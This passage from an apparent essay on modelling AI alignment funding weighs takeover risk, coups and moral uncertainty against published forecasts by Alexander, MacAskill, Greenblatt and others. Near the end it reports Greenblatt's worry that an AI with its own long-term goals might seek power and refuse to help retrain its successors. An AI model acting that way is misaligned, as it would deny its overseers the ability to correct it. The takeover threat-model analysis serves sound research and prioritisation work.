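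Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of existential catastrophe is 2 per cent, and a surviving civilisation achieves 19 per cent of the best feasible value. If it is badly run, the risk is 38 per cent, and a surviving civilisation achieves only 1 per cent. These two values average 10 per cent. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world was badly run, so the expected value of the future they save is only 1.9 per cent.

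This result assumes that the work removes the same fraction of the risk in both worlds. Removing 5 per cent of the risk, for instance, would lower it by 1.9 percentage points in the badly run world and 0.1 in the well-run one. If the work instead removed one percentage point in each, the relevant average would still be 10 per cent. A modeller therefore has to ask whether a project reduces risk by a fraction or by a fixed amount.

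The correlation could also go the other way. Forethought considers the possibility of future software getting far more out of each unit of computing power than today's. Dangerous AI would then arrive faster and takeover would be more likely, but people who avoided it could create more value with the same computers. Forethought thinks the argument about badly run worlds is stronger, but calls this debatable. The economist Phil Trammell raised the general issue in 2018 in *Which World Gets Saved*, which argues that minimising existential risk may not maximise expected value, because the world someone saves may differ from the average one.

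### Using distributions instead of single numbers

Testing a few values of each input shows possible results but not how likely they are. To estimate their likelihood, a modeller can give each input a probability distribution, draw a value from each, calculate the gain, and repeat this thousands of times. The modeller should draw the controller probabilities as a set that sums to one, and should jointly draw any inputs that depend on each other.

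*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by the health economist Alex Bates, is an early example of this method. It won a third prize in a 2023 contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Bates started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which six things must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each was, given that the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the typical answers gave a risk of 18.7 per cent.

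Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each time drawing one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers. He took the technique from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have not detected alien civilisations. In about half of the simulations, the risk was below 3 per cent. A single low answer can produce a low result that no high answer can reverse. For example, four answers of 60 per cent followed by one of 10 per cent give a risk of about 1.3 per cent, which stays the same even if the last answer is 100 per cent.

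Bates's headline risk figure was 1.6 per cent, the geometric mean of the odds in his simulations. This is in effect the 5,000th root of the product of all 5,000 odds, so very low results pulled it down a long way. The ordinary average of the same simulations was 9.65 per cent. In a forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, several readers argued that the ordinary average is the right one for decisions. One imagined a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, with a chance of winning that is equally likely to be 1 or 49 per cent. The overall chance is 25 per cent, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds implies a chance below 10 per cent, at which the bet would lose money on average.

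Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean, and that the spread of results mattered more than any average. He gave the example of a house that has a 50 per cent chance of catching fire each year if a bad electrician did the wiring and a 1 per cent chance otherwise. An owner who assumed a middling risk would buy expensive insurance, but it would be more sensible to find out who did the wiring.

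This is a good argument for keeping the distribution, but the critics are right about the average. An expected-value model needs the ordinary average, and drawing independent inputs at random does not change that average. As one critic pointed out, Bates could have got almost the same 9.65 per cent by multiplying the ordinary averages of the answers to each question.

His critics found other limits:

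- People who gave a low answer to one question may have tended to give low answers to others, but the method mixes different people's answers as if they were unrelated. Bates himself called it "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".
- A few extreme answers had a large effect. When Bates removed the most extreme ones at a reader's suggestion, the geometric mean rose to about 7 per cent.
- A model that multiplies six uncertain steps will tend to give a low risk whatever the subject. Six steps at 50 per cent each give 1.6 per cent. If AI could cause a catastrophe in several independent ways, the structure itself would be wrong.
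- Saying that the risk is either 1 or 19 per cent helps to choose a project only if the project cannot change which of the two is true. If it can, dividing the risk in this way makes the project look less useful than it is.

The last criticism suggests that alignment models should put probability distributions over things the funder cannot influence, then calculate what the work changes in each case.

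This can be done by hand for the running example. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the original controller probabilities are right and a 30 per cent chance that the pessimistic ones are. The small group's value could be 0.1, −0.5 or −5, independently of which probabilities are right. V_M stays at 0.1.

| Value of the small group | Chance | Value gap with original probabilities | Value gap with pessimistic probabilities |
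|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| −0.5 | 15% | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| −5 | 5% | −0.71 | −1.86 |

The average value gap is about 0.18, so reducing takeover risk by one percentage point gains 0.0018 in expectation. The gap has a 9.5 per cent chance of being negative, in which case the work does harm. The most likely gap, 0.31, is much higher than the average because a few very bad cases pull the average down.

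The average gap also depends on assuming that the values and probabilities are independent. If the value of −5 could occur only with the pessimistic probabilities, perhaps because the same political decay makes coups more common and their leaders crueller, the average gap would fall to about 0.15, even though each input's distribution stayed the same.

### Uncertainty about the value scale

A modeller might be unsure what makes a future good, and distributions over facts do not cover this uncertainty. For example, they might not know whether to care mainly about people alive today, about how well civilisation uses all the resources it can reach, or about preventing suffering. The value gap can be positive under one of these views and negative under another.

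The simplest approach is to calculate the gap on each view and average the results, weighting each by the modeller's credence (degree of belief) in that view. Suppose the gap is 0.31 for someone who cares about people alive today, 0.05 on the resource view and −4 on the suffering view, with credences of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The average is 0.186 + 0.015 − 0.4, or about −0.2, which is negative only because of the suffering view, the one in which the modeller has the least confidence.

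*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) studies this problem formally. In one of its examples, an agent gives a moral theory only 1 per cent credence, but the theory scores the agent's two options at −10,000 and −1,000, which is enough to outweigh the other theories. The paper finds that averaging allows this and that taking the median prevents it completely. A trimmed mean, which discards some of the weight at each end before averaging, prevents it to some extent. The table applies these methods to the three views above.

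| Method | Combined value gap |
|---|---|
| Average weighted by credence | −0.20 |
| Average after trimming 5% from each end | −0.02 |
| Average after trimming 10% from each end | 0.21 |
| Median | 0.31 |

The trimmed mean depends on how much the modeller trims. The median has the opposite weakness to the average, because it ignores how much is at stake. Here a view with 60 per cent credence determines the median, and would still do so if the suffering view gave a gap of −4,000.

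Part of the difficulty is choosing a common unit. Each view's values are unique only up to a positive linear transformation, so nothing within the suffering view makes its −4 comparable with another view's 0.31. The modeller could rescale every view so that its worst and best futures are equally far apart. If the suffering view's original range were twenty times as wide as the others, its gap would become −0.2 and the weighted average about +0.18. But someone who agrees with the suffering view that more is at stake would object that this rescaling removes its central claim.

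Beckstead and Thomas also argue that anyone who handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility must be reckless if they give any credence to a reckless theory. So a modeller who uses the weighted average cannot avoid the influence of extreme outcomes by being fairly sure that value has a lower limit.

An all-or-nothing scale treats almost every future as either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this view is not robust to moral and empirical uncertainty. A modeller who gives it 50 per cent credence, and the rest to a scale with many intermediate values, still has reason to care about the difference between a mediocre controller and a good one.

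Because there is no agreed method for combining the views, a modeller should show the gap on each view first. If all the gaps are positive, the choice of method cannot change the sign. If their signs differ, the modeller should say which method produced the answer and how much credence the opposing view would need to reverse it. In the example, the suffering view reverses the sign of the weighted average once its credence exceeds about 5 per cent, provided the credences in the other two views stay in a ratio of two to one.

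### Choosing what to research next

Studying an input is useful only if the result could change the decision, so the inputs with the widest ranges are not always the best ones to study. The value of information is the expected value of choosing after learning the result, minus the expected value of choosing now.

Under the running example's distribution, a funder choosing now between alignment work and doing nothing would pick alignment work and expect to gain 0.0018 per point of risk removed. Suppose the funder could first learn the small group's true value. If it were 0.1 or −0.5, alignment work would still have a positive expected gain. If it were −5, which has a 5 per cent probability, the funder would do nothing and avoid an expected loss of 0.0106. The information is therefore worth about 0.0005. Learning only which set of controller probabilities is right would be worth nothing, because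 the expected gain is positive under both.

The table adds uncertainty about the value of misaligned takeover, which is now equally likely to be −0.1 or 0.3. Its average is still 0.1. In the last column, the funder could instead spend the money on a project certain to gain 0.001.

| What the funder learns | Value if the alternative is doing nothing | Value if the alternative gains 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
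| Value of the small group | 0.00053 | 0.00058 |
| Controller probabilities | 0 | 0.00017 |
| Value of misaligned takeover | 0.00009 | 0.00059 |

If a funder has a good alternative project, learning the value of misaligned takeover becomes about six times as useful and ranks first among the research questions. The controller probabilities also become worth studying, because the alternative is better under the pessimistic set. A funder therefore needs to know what else the money could fund before choosing a research question.

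Learning two inputs together can also be worth more than learning each separately. When the alternative is doing nothing, learning the controller probabilities alone is worth nothing, but learning them along with the small group's value is worth about 0.00055, slightly more than learning that value alone. The probabilities become useful once the funder knows that the small group's value is −0.5, because the pessimistic probabilities then make the work harmful.

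All these figures are upper limits because they assume that research gives a definite answer. A study that might be wrong is worth less, and a question that no study could answer is not worth funding however high it ranks. Evidence about who could overrule an AI company's leaders is probably easier to collect than evidence about how a ruler with unlimited power would behave.

Bates looked for useful questions by comparing the answers behind his low-risk simulations with those behind his high-risk ones. Among the questions about AI escaping control, the most informative was whether a misaligned AI's power would grow until it permanently disempowered humanity. His respondents put the probability at 57 per cent on average, and those who considered themselves experts at about 76 per cent. Bates concluded that funders should learn more about whether people could contain such a system.

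That would help estimate m. But learning m changes the decision only if the work also shifts control, or if the work removes a fixed fraction of the risk and the funder is comparing it with another project.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger AI poses over the next century. People who disagree about alignment funding could do something similar with the model to identify questions worth studying. They could exchange one input at a time and see which exchange brings their answers closest together. If two people still reach opposite conclusions after adopting the same controller probabilities, more research on those probabilities will not settle their dispute.

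## Comparing published estimates

People who publish forecasts about AI rarely state them as inputs to an equation. To use a forecast, a modeller has to write down what the author states, which inputs the author leaves out, and the scale on which the author judges futures. The modeller then fills the gaps with their own assumptions. An author who supplied some of the numbers hasn't endorsed the result, so the calculations below are published estimates only where the text credits them to somebody.

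### Alexander's forecasts

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander makes several forecasts about a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. Given the effort companies now put into safety, he sees a 20 per cent chance that the first AIs past this point will want to do so. If companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he would put it at 50 per cent.

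If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30 per cent chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. The AI might be partly misaligned or aligned to a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or engineered pandemic might come first. He doesn't divide the 30 per cent among these causes.

| Input | What Alexander states | What the equation still needs |
|---|---|---|
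| Takeover probability (m) | 20% that the first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | Whether partly misaligned AI also counts |
| Effect of alignment work (d) | 20 points of "p(doom)", his probability of catastrophe, between a very good alignment team and a mediocre one | The level of risk with each team |
| Controller probabilities (q) | An abhorrent regime is one cause of the 30% | The regime's share of the 30%, and every other controller |
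| Conditional values (V) | Most successful coups "probably go fine" | Numbers on a scale that also covers misaligned takeover |

As a first calculation, suppose that a takeover and a curtailed future both score 0, every other future scores 1, and takeover risk is 30 per cent with the mediocre team and 10 per cent with the good one. The expected value is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with the mediocre team and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 with the good one. The good team would do no net good if its work raised the probability of a curtailed future, given no takeover, from 30 per cent to about 46 per cent, the value of c at which 0.9 × (1 − c) = 0.49. This threshold changes little at other levels of takeover risk with the same 20-point gap. It is 44 per cent if the risks are 20 and 0 per cent, and 47.5 per cent if they are 40 and 20 per cent.

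An increase of 16 points is large, especially because an abhorrent regime is only one of the causes. If such a regime accounted for a third of the original 30 per cent, its probability would have to rise from 10 to about 26 per cent. A good alignment team would presumably also make partial misalignment less likely, which would raise the threshold further.

The threshold depends more on the value of a curtailed future. If a curtailed future is worth half as much as a good one, the 30 per cent would have to rise to about 68 per cent before the alignment work did harm. If it is worth −1, the figure would only have to rise to about 34 per cent. If it is worth less than about −2.3, the work would do harm even at 30 per cent.

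Alexander's view of coups suggests that values this low would be unusual. He argues that a secure dictator in a very rich world would have no reason for brutality except sadism, and that most people aren't that sadistic. Settlers around distant stars would also be beyond the dictator's reach, because nothing travels faster than light. On this view, most successful coups wouldn't belong in the 30 per cent. If a quarter of them turned out badly, the probability of a coup would have to rise by about 62 percentage points for coups alone to raise the 30 per cent to 46. It is hard to imagine alignment research having such a large side effect.

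Alexander also thinks a coup by a company would be difficult because the chief executive would need accomplices on the alignment and security teams. He compares this to a hospital boss persuading doctors to kill the boss's political enemies through deliberate medical errors. The comparison is persuasive while people do the alignment and security work, but much less so if obedient AI replaces them. A government coup worries Alexander more, though he can imagine Americans having many chances to discover and prevent one.

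Scoring every other future at 1 is more optimistic than Alexander's own estimates. They imply a 56 per cent chance of neither elimination nor curtailment (0.8 × 0.7), but he gives only a 40 per cent chance that the world of 2100 looks like utopia to its inhabitants, and a 20 per cent chance that it also looks like utopia to us. If the 20 per cent scores 1 and the other 36 per cent scores 0.5, the average value given no takeover falls from 0.7 to 0.475. The categories may also overlap. Alexander mentions futures in which entertainment keeps people very happy but they lose important parts of human life. Such a future could count both as a utopia to its inhabitants and as a permanent loss of potential.

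The 20 per cent is a rounded figure. Alexander sees a 40 per cent chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return. That possibility lowers his p(doom) by only a few points, rather than to 12 per cent, because pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer and because a pause mostly postpones the danger. He rounds his estimates with and without a possible pause to 20. Almost no single research project could realistically reduce the risk by a few points, so his figure can't serve as a baseline for measuring one project's effect.

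### The Surviving and Flourishing model

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, asks whether people who care about the long-term future should concentrate on avoiding catastrophe or on improving the futures in which humanity avoids it. In a supplement written with Philip Trammell, he approximates the expected value of the future as

EV ≈ S × F

S, for Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided. A value of 1 represents a "best feasible" future, which only one in 10,000 possible futures would surpass.

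MacAskill illustrates the model with an S of 80 per cent and an F of 10 per cent, which are close to his own views and give an expected value of 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.001, and raising F by one point adds 0.008. Removing the risk of catastrophe completely would add 0.02, whereas making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 0.72. In general, a one-point rise in F adds S/F times as much value as a one-point rise in S, and raising F to 100 per cent adds S(1−F) / [F(1−S)] times as much as raising S to 100 per cent.

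| S | F | Value of one point of F relative to one point of S | Value of perfecting F relative to perfecting S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell think that Flourishing is a problem of about 100 times the scale of preventing catastrophe, and guess that it is 10 to 100 times more neglected. Most people want to stay alive, so they will probably demand protection from catastrophe once they recognise the danger. At the US government's valuation of a life, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of everyone in the country dying. Nobody has a comparable interest in how people use distant galaxies.

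Against this, they guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable. An individual company can pay for alignment research, but new rules for space or for the rights of AI systems need governments to agree, and some people would oppose them out of self-interest. MacAskill and Trammell take some encouragement from AI safety, which also seemed intractable a decade earlier. Multiplying their three guesses would favour Flourishing by a factor of 10 to 1,000. They claim only that the two deserve priority of at least the same order. This caution seems right, because each factor is a guess and tractability is the least certain.

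### What a point of Flourishing means for control

The factor of 8 compares a point of value (F) with a point of probability (S), so it doesn't directly compare alignment with work on who gains control. Suppose two controllers are equally likely and worth 0.18 and 0.02, so that F is 10 per cent. Moving one percentage point of probability from the worse controller to the better one raises F by only 0.16 points. This adds 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.00128 to the expected value, about 1.3 times as much as a point of S. The factor would reach 8 only if the worse controller were worth nothing and the better one achieved the best feasible future.

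Flourishing also covers much more than control, including the values developers give to AI, the treatment of digital minds and how people make collective decisions. MacAskill and Trammell point out that many people already want to prevent authoritarian rule, so some work on control isn't very neglected. But they think work on preventing AI-enabled military coups, which very few people study, could be among the most effective.

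S also differs from 1−m. An outcome counts as a failure to survive only if it fixes the value of the future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Pandemics and nuclear wars can therefore reduce S, while some AI takeovers and human coups reduce F instead. MacAskill and Trammell considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, as the equation here does. They rejected this because the boundary is blurry and because futures outside human control might still have value, which some people should be trying to increase.

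In the running example, misaligned takeover is worth 0.1 on average, but 65 per cent of takeovers in the earlier breakdown leave nothing of value. Only those takeovers reduce S, so S is 1 − 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.87 and F is 0.348 / 0.87 = 0.4. A modeller who entered 0.87 as 1−m would get an m of 0.13 instead of 0.2, understating the chance of misaligned takeover by more than a third.

The zero point raises another difficulty if aliens exist. MacAskill and Trammell think there is perhaps about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no life from Earth did. If they would, a civilisation from Earth would displace some alien civilisations, which makes avoiding extinction less valuable than it first appears. But a misaligned AI that spread through space would displace some too. If it displaced as many as a human civilisation would, the same loss would appear in V_M and in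 every V_i, and the value gap wouldn't change. MacAskill and Trammell deal with this by using takeover by a spreading, unconscious AI with a worthless goal as their zero point.

### If China won the AI race

One participant in an online discussion, *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, estimated that about two-fifths of the harm from a Chinese victory would come from a higher risk of misaligned takeover, and three-fifths from a worse future if no such takeover occurred. The participant confirmed that the second share includes the possibility of party leadership using AI to take over the world.

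If we write U for American victory and C for Chinese victory, the harm is

(m_C − m_U)(V_U − V_M) + (1 − m_C)(V_U − V_C)

Here V_U and V_C are the average values of the future under each, given no misaligned takeover. If m_U is 20 per cent, V_M is 0.1, V_U is 0.5 and V_C is 0.3, an m_C of 40 per cent makes the two terms 0.08 and 0.12, which matches the split. But if V_C were 0.45, an m_C of about 26 per cent would also match it, and the total harm would be 0.06 instead of 0.20. The split therefore can't show how bad a Chinese victory would be. It is also a tentative estimate, given with a "maybe".

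The participant who proposed the split also noted that China is more likely to win if the race is close, and a close race probably makes a misaligned takeover more likely whoever wins. Part of the two-fifths may therefore measure the danger of racing. Another participant gave takeover risk somewhat more weight, because a larger American lead would give the United States time for safety work without international cooperation. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* mainly asks whether a "pretty good" future is good enough. It also says that far fewer people in China seem to understand the risks of misaligned superintelligence, though this may only reflect the West's lead in AI research.

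Few policies decide which country reaches AGI first. A participant suggested that a more realistic choice is between China reaching AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States and 3 to 6 months after. A policy that extends the US lead by a few months should get credit only for the difference those months make, which could be a small fraction of the total harm. One person also questioned people's reasons, having heard the same individuals stress takeover risk in one setting and Chinese values in another, apparently depending on what would persuade their listeners.

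### A simulation with a corruption risk

Game of AGI, a program that the user crizCraig posted on GitHub, includes the chance that the first developers of AGI are corrupt. It draws its inputs from bell curves, calculates the risk of existential catastrophe and repeats this many times.

The corruption risk depends mainly on how many groups develop AGI. With n groups the risk is n^(−4.3), which is 100 per cent for one group and about 5 per cent for two. More time for others to copy the first system, more spending on oversight and more potential whistleblowers all lower the risk. With every default input at its mean, the formula gives a risk of about 23 per cent. Fully funding oversight, at a default cost of $200 million, would cut that to about 1 per cent. These results depend on the exponent of 4.3, which no evidence supports.

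In each run, the program randomly sets whether the developers are corrupt. If they aren't, alignment work can make unsafe AI safe. With the mean inputs, AI has a 95 per cent chance of being safe without this work. The default safety budget is a hundredth of the ideal one, so the work lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 5 to 4.98 per cent. With the ideal budget, it would lower the risk to 3 per cent. If the developers are corrupt, safety work is "moot", according to a comment in the code, and the risk stays at 5 per cent.

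The program assigns no values to outcomes and treats a corrupt group with safe AI as no catastrophe, so in this model corruption wastes alignment work but can never make it harmful. A note in the code describes corruption as equivalent to existential risk, but the program doesn't calculate it that way. If every corrupt case counted as a catastrophe, the overall risk at the mean inputs would be about 27 per cent instead of 5. The program is useful for showing how a model could include competition and oversight, but its output shouldn't count as a forecast.

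### The estimates side by side

Other estimates each cover a single input. One team of AI forecasters guessed that the chance of a company's chief executive becoming dictator, given no AI takeover, is between 2 and 20 per cent, and higher if several people could seize power together. This probability is already conditional, so it can be used directly in the equation as part of the small group's q. The forum commenter who estimated about a 40 per cent chance of gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power put the chance of direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10 per cent after safety measures.

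In the discussion about China, a participant says Ryan Greenblatt thinks that spending 5 per cent more resources than short-term commercial interests justify would reduce takeover risk to 50 per cent. According to a clarification on the same page, this means a reasonable chance of avoiding takeover, not sufficient safety.

| Estimate by | Takeover probability | Reduction from alignment work | Controller probabilities | Shift in control from alignment work | Values |
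|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 20% | 20 points between good and mediocre teams | Part of a 30% chance of curtailed potential | – | Most coups probably fine |
| MacAskill | Part of a 20% chance of not surviving | – | – | – | 10% of the best feasible value, given survival |
| Davidson | About 10% | – | About 10% for a coup in the United States | – | Leans towards human takeover being worse than AI takeover |
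| Greenblatt | About 50% with 5% extra resources | – | – | – | A takeover kills about half of all people |
| Participant in the China discussion | Higher if China wins | – | – | – | Worse if China wins |
| crizCraig, at mean inputs | About 5% for any existential catastrophe | 0.02 to 2 points if developers aren't corrupt | 23% for corrupt developers | – | – |
| Forecasting team | – | – | 2–20% for a chief executive | – | – |
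| Forum commenter | About 10% | – | About 40%, including gradual disempowerment | – | – |

Garfinkel's forecast about democracy doesn't fit any of the columns because it doesn't specify who would direct advanced AI. None of the sources in the table estimates how much alignment work changes who gains control, even though a shift of less than one point could cancel the benefit in the running example. Leaving this input out of a model effectively sets it to zero.

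Numbers from one row can't reliably fill gaps in another when the estimates use different definitions. Alexander's 20 per cent is his probability that AIs will want to eliminate humanity. Redwood Research, which published Greenblatt's fatality estimates, defines takeover as any seizure of effectively all power by misaligned AIs, unless they acquire it through deals they mostly honour. Greenblatt estimates that a misaligned takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Treating Alexander's 20 per cent as the probability of extinction and dividing it by 0.25 would give an 80 per cent probability of takeover, which contradicts his 56 per cent chance that humanity keeps its potential.

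### Which disagreements could change the sign

People who disagree about alignment funding may disagree about facts, values, definitions or the structure of the model. The table sorts the main disputes by kind and by their effect on the value of alignment work.

| Disagreement | Kind | Could it make alignment work harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| How likely a misaligned takeover is | Fact | Only if the work also shifts control |
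| How much alignment work shifts control | Fact | Yes |
| Whether secure dictators would be cruel | Fact | Yes, if some would be worse than misaligned AI |
| How much worse suffering is than happiness is good | Value | Yes |
| Whether an AI civilisation would be valuable in itself | Value | Yes, if it could match the average human controller |
| How far ordinary good futures fall short of the best | Fact and value | No, as long as they are better than misaligned takeover |
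| Whether a coup counts as a failure to survive | Definition | No, if the modeller is consistent |
| Whether a bad controller wastes alignment work or turns it to harm | Structure | Yes |

Greenblatt seems to put takeover risk substantially higher than Alexander does. Alexander gives 50 per cent if companies follow ordinary commercial incentives, while Greenblatt reportedly gives about 50 per cent even if they do somewhat more than that. If alignment work only reduces m, both should agree that it helps. But if it also shifts who controls advanced AI, a difference this large can determine whether it helps or harms, as in the running example.

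The case for expecting such a shift is still qualitative. In an August 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt worried about a government whose entire workforce was AI that did whatever it was told. Human staff can obstruct or expose a villainous order, even a legal one, and society may depend on that more than people realise. He doubted that built-in restrictions would solve the problem, because powerful governments would override them, leaving only ordinary users restricted.

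Yet Greenblatt prefers AI that faithfully represents its user, with some restrictions, to AI that pursues its own idea of the good. An AI with long-term values of its own might seek power to promote them. It might also refuse to help retrain its successors, and developers would struggle to tell whether the refusal was principled or a sign of misalignment. So the developer's choice of target can lower m while making a bad controller more likely, or do the reverse. A modeller who considered only one of Greenblatt's concerns would be misled about which target is better.

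Disagreements over values can be just as decisive. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve 4 to 10 times the weight of good things such as happiness. Suppose an average surviving future contains 0.11 units of good and 0.01 of bad, and a misaligned takeover is worth 0. Survival is then worth 0.1 if good and bad count equally, 0.07 if bad counts four times as much, 0.01 if it counts ten times as much, and a negative amount if it counts more than eleven times as much. MacAskill still suspects that securing good outcomes usually deserves priority over preventing astronomical suffering, partly because he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create terrible things.

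Barnett's doubts about human control could also change the sign of alignment's expected value for a total utilitarian. Davidson's narrower comparison could do so only if control by a small group were likely enough, or bad enough, to outweigh the expected value of alignment under other controllers.

Some models are built in a way that rules out harm from alignment. MacAskill and Trammell explicitly assume that F is positive, so any increase in S is good. They acknowledge that F could be negative in the worlds where someone prevents a catastrophe, because very dangerous worlds may also be prone to threats and mass suffering. The simulation always treats corruption as neutral for alignment work. Neither result is evidence against the worry that obedient AI helps bad rulers, because neither model includes a way for that to happen.

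Timing is another structural choice. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that people comparing early and late arrivals of AGI neglect how the value of the future after an averted takeover might differ between the two. If alignment work reduced takeover risk by two percentage points when AGI came early and by one when it came late, and the value gaps were 0.2 and 0.5 respectively, the gains would be 0.004 and 0.005. Preparing for late arrival would then be worth more, even though it reduced risk less. Both gains are positive, so timing here affects only which case takes priority.

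### Which disagreements change only the priority

People who agree that alignment work helps may still rank it differently against work on who gains control. The next table compares removing one percentage point of takeover risk with moving one percentage point of conditional probability from a bad controller to a good one (in Alexander's case, from a coup to a good outcome).

| View | One point less takeover risk | One point moved to a good controller | Ratio |
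|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.0031 | 0.0040 | 1.3 |
| Alexander's figures, if every coup turns out badly | 0.0070 | 0.0080 | 1.1 |
| Alexander's figures, if a quarter of coups do | 0.0070 | 0.0020 | 0.3 |
| MacAskill's figures, with controllers worth 0.18 and 0.02 | 0.0010 | 0.0013 | 1.3 |

Alexander's rows use the simple scale, which scores bad outcomes 0 and all others 1. His belief that most coups would turn out fine reduces the value of preventing one by a factor of four, which makes alignment work clearly more valuable per point than work on control. On the other views, the two are close enough in value that the better choice would depend on the cost per point. If the same money could shift control by two points or reduce takeover risk by one, shifting control would be worth more in every row except the one that assumes most coups would turn out fine.

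These ratios may matter less than ability for someone choosing a career. MacAskill and Trammell expect personal fit to settle many choices between Surviving and Flourishing. Alexander similarly thinks that even small differences in aptitude outweigh any general difference in effectiveness between safety research and political activism for a pause.
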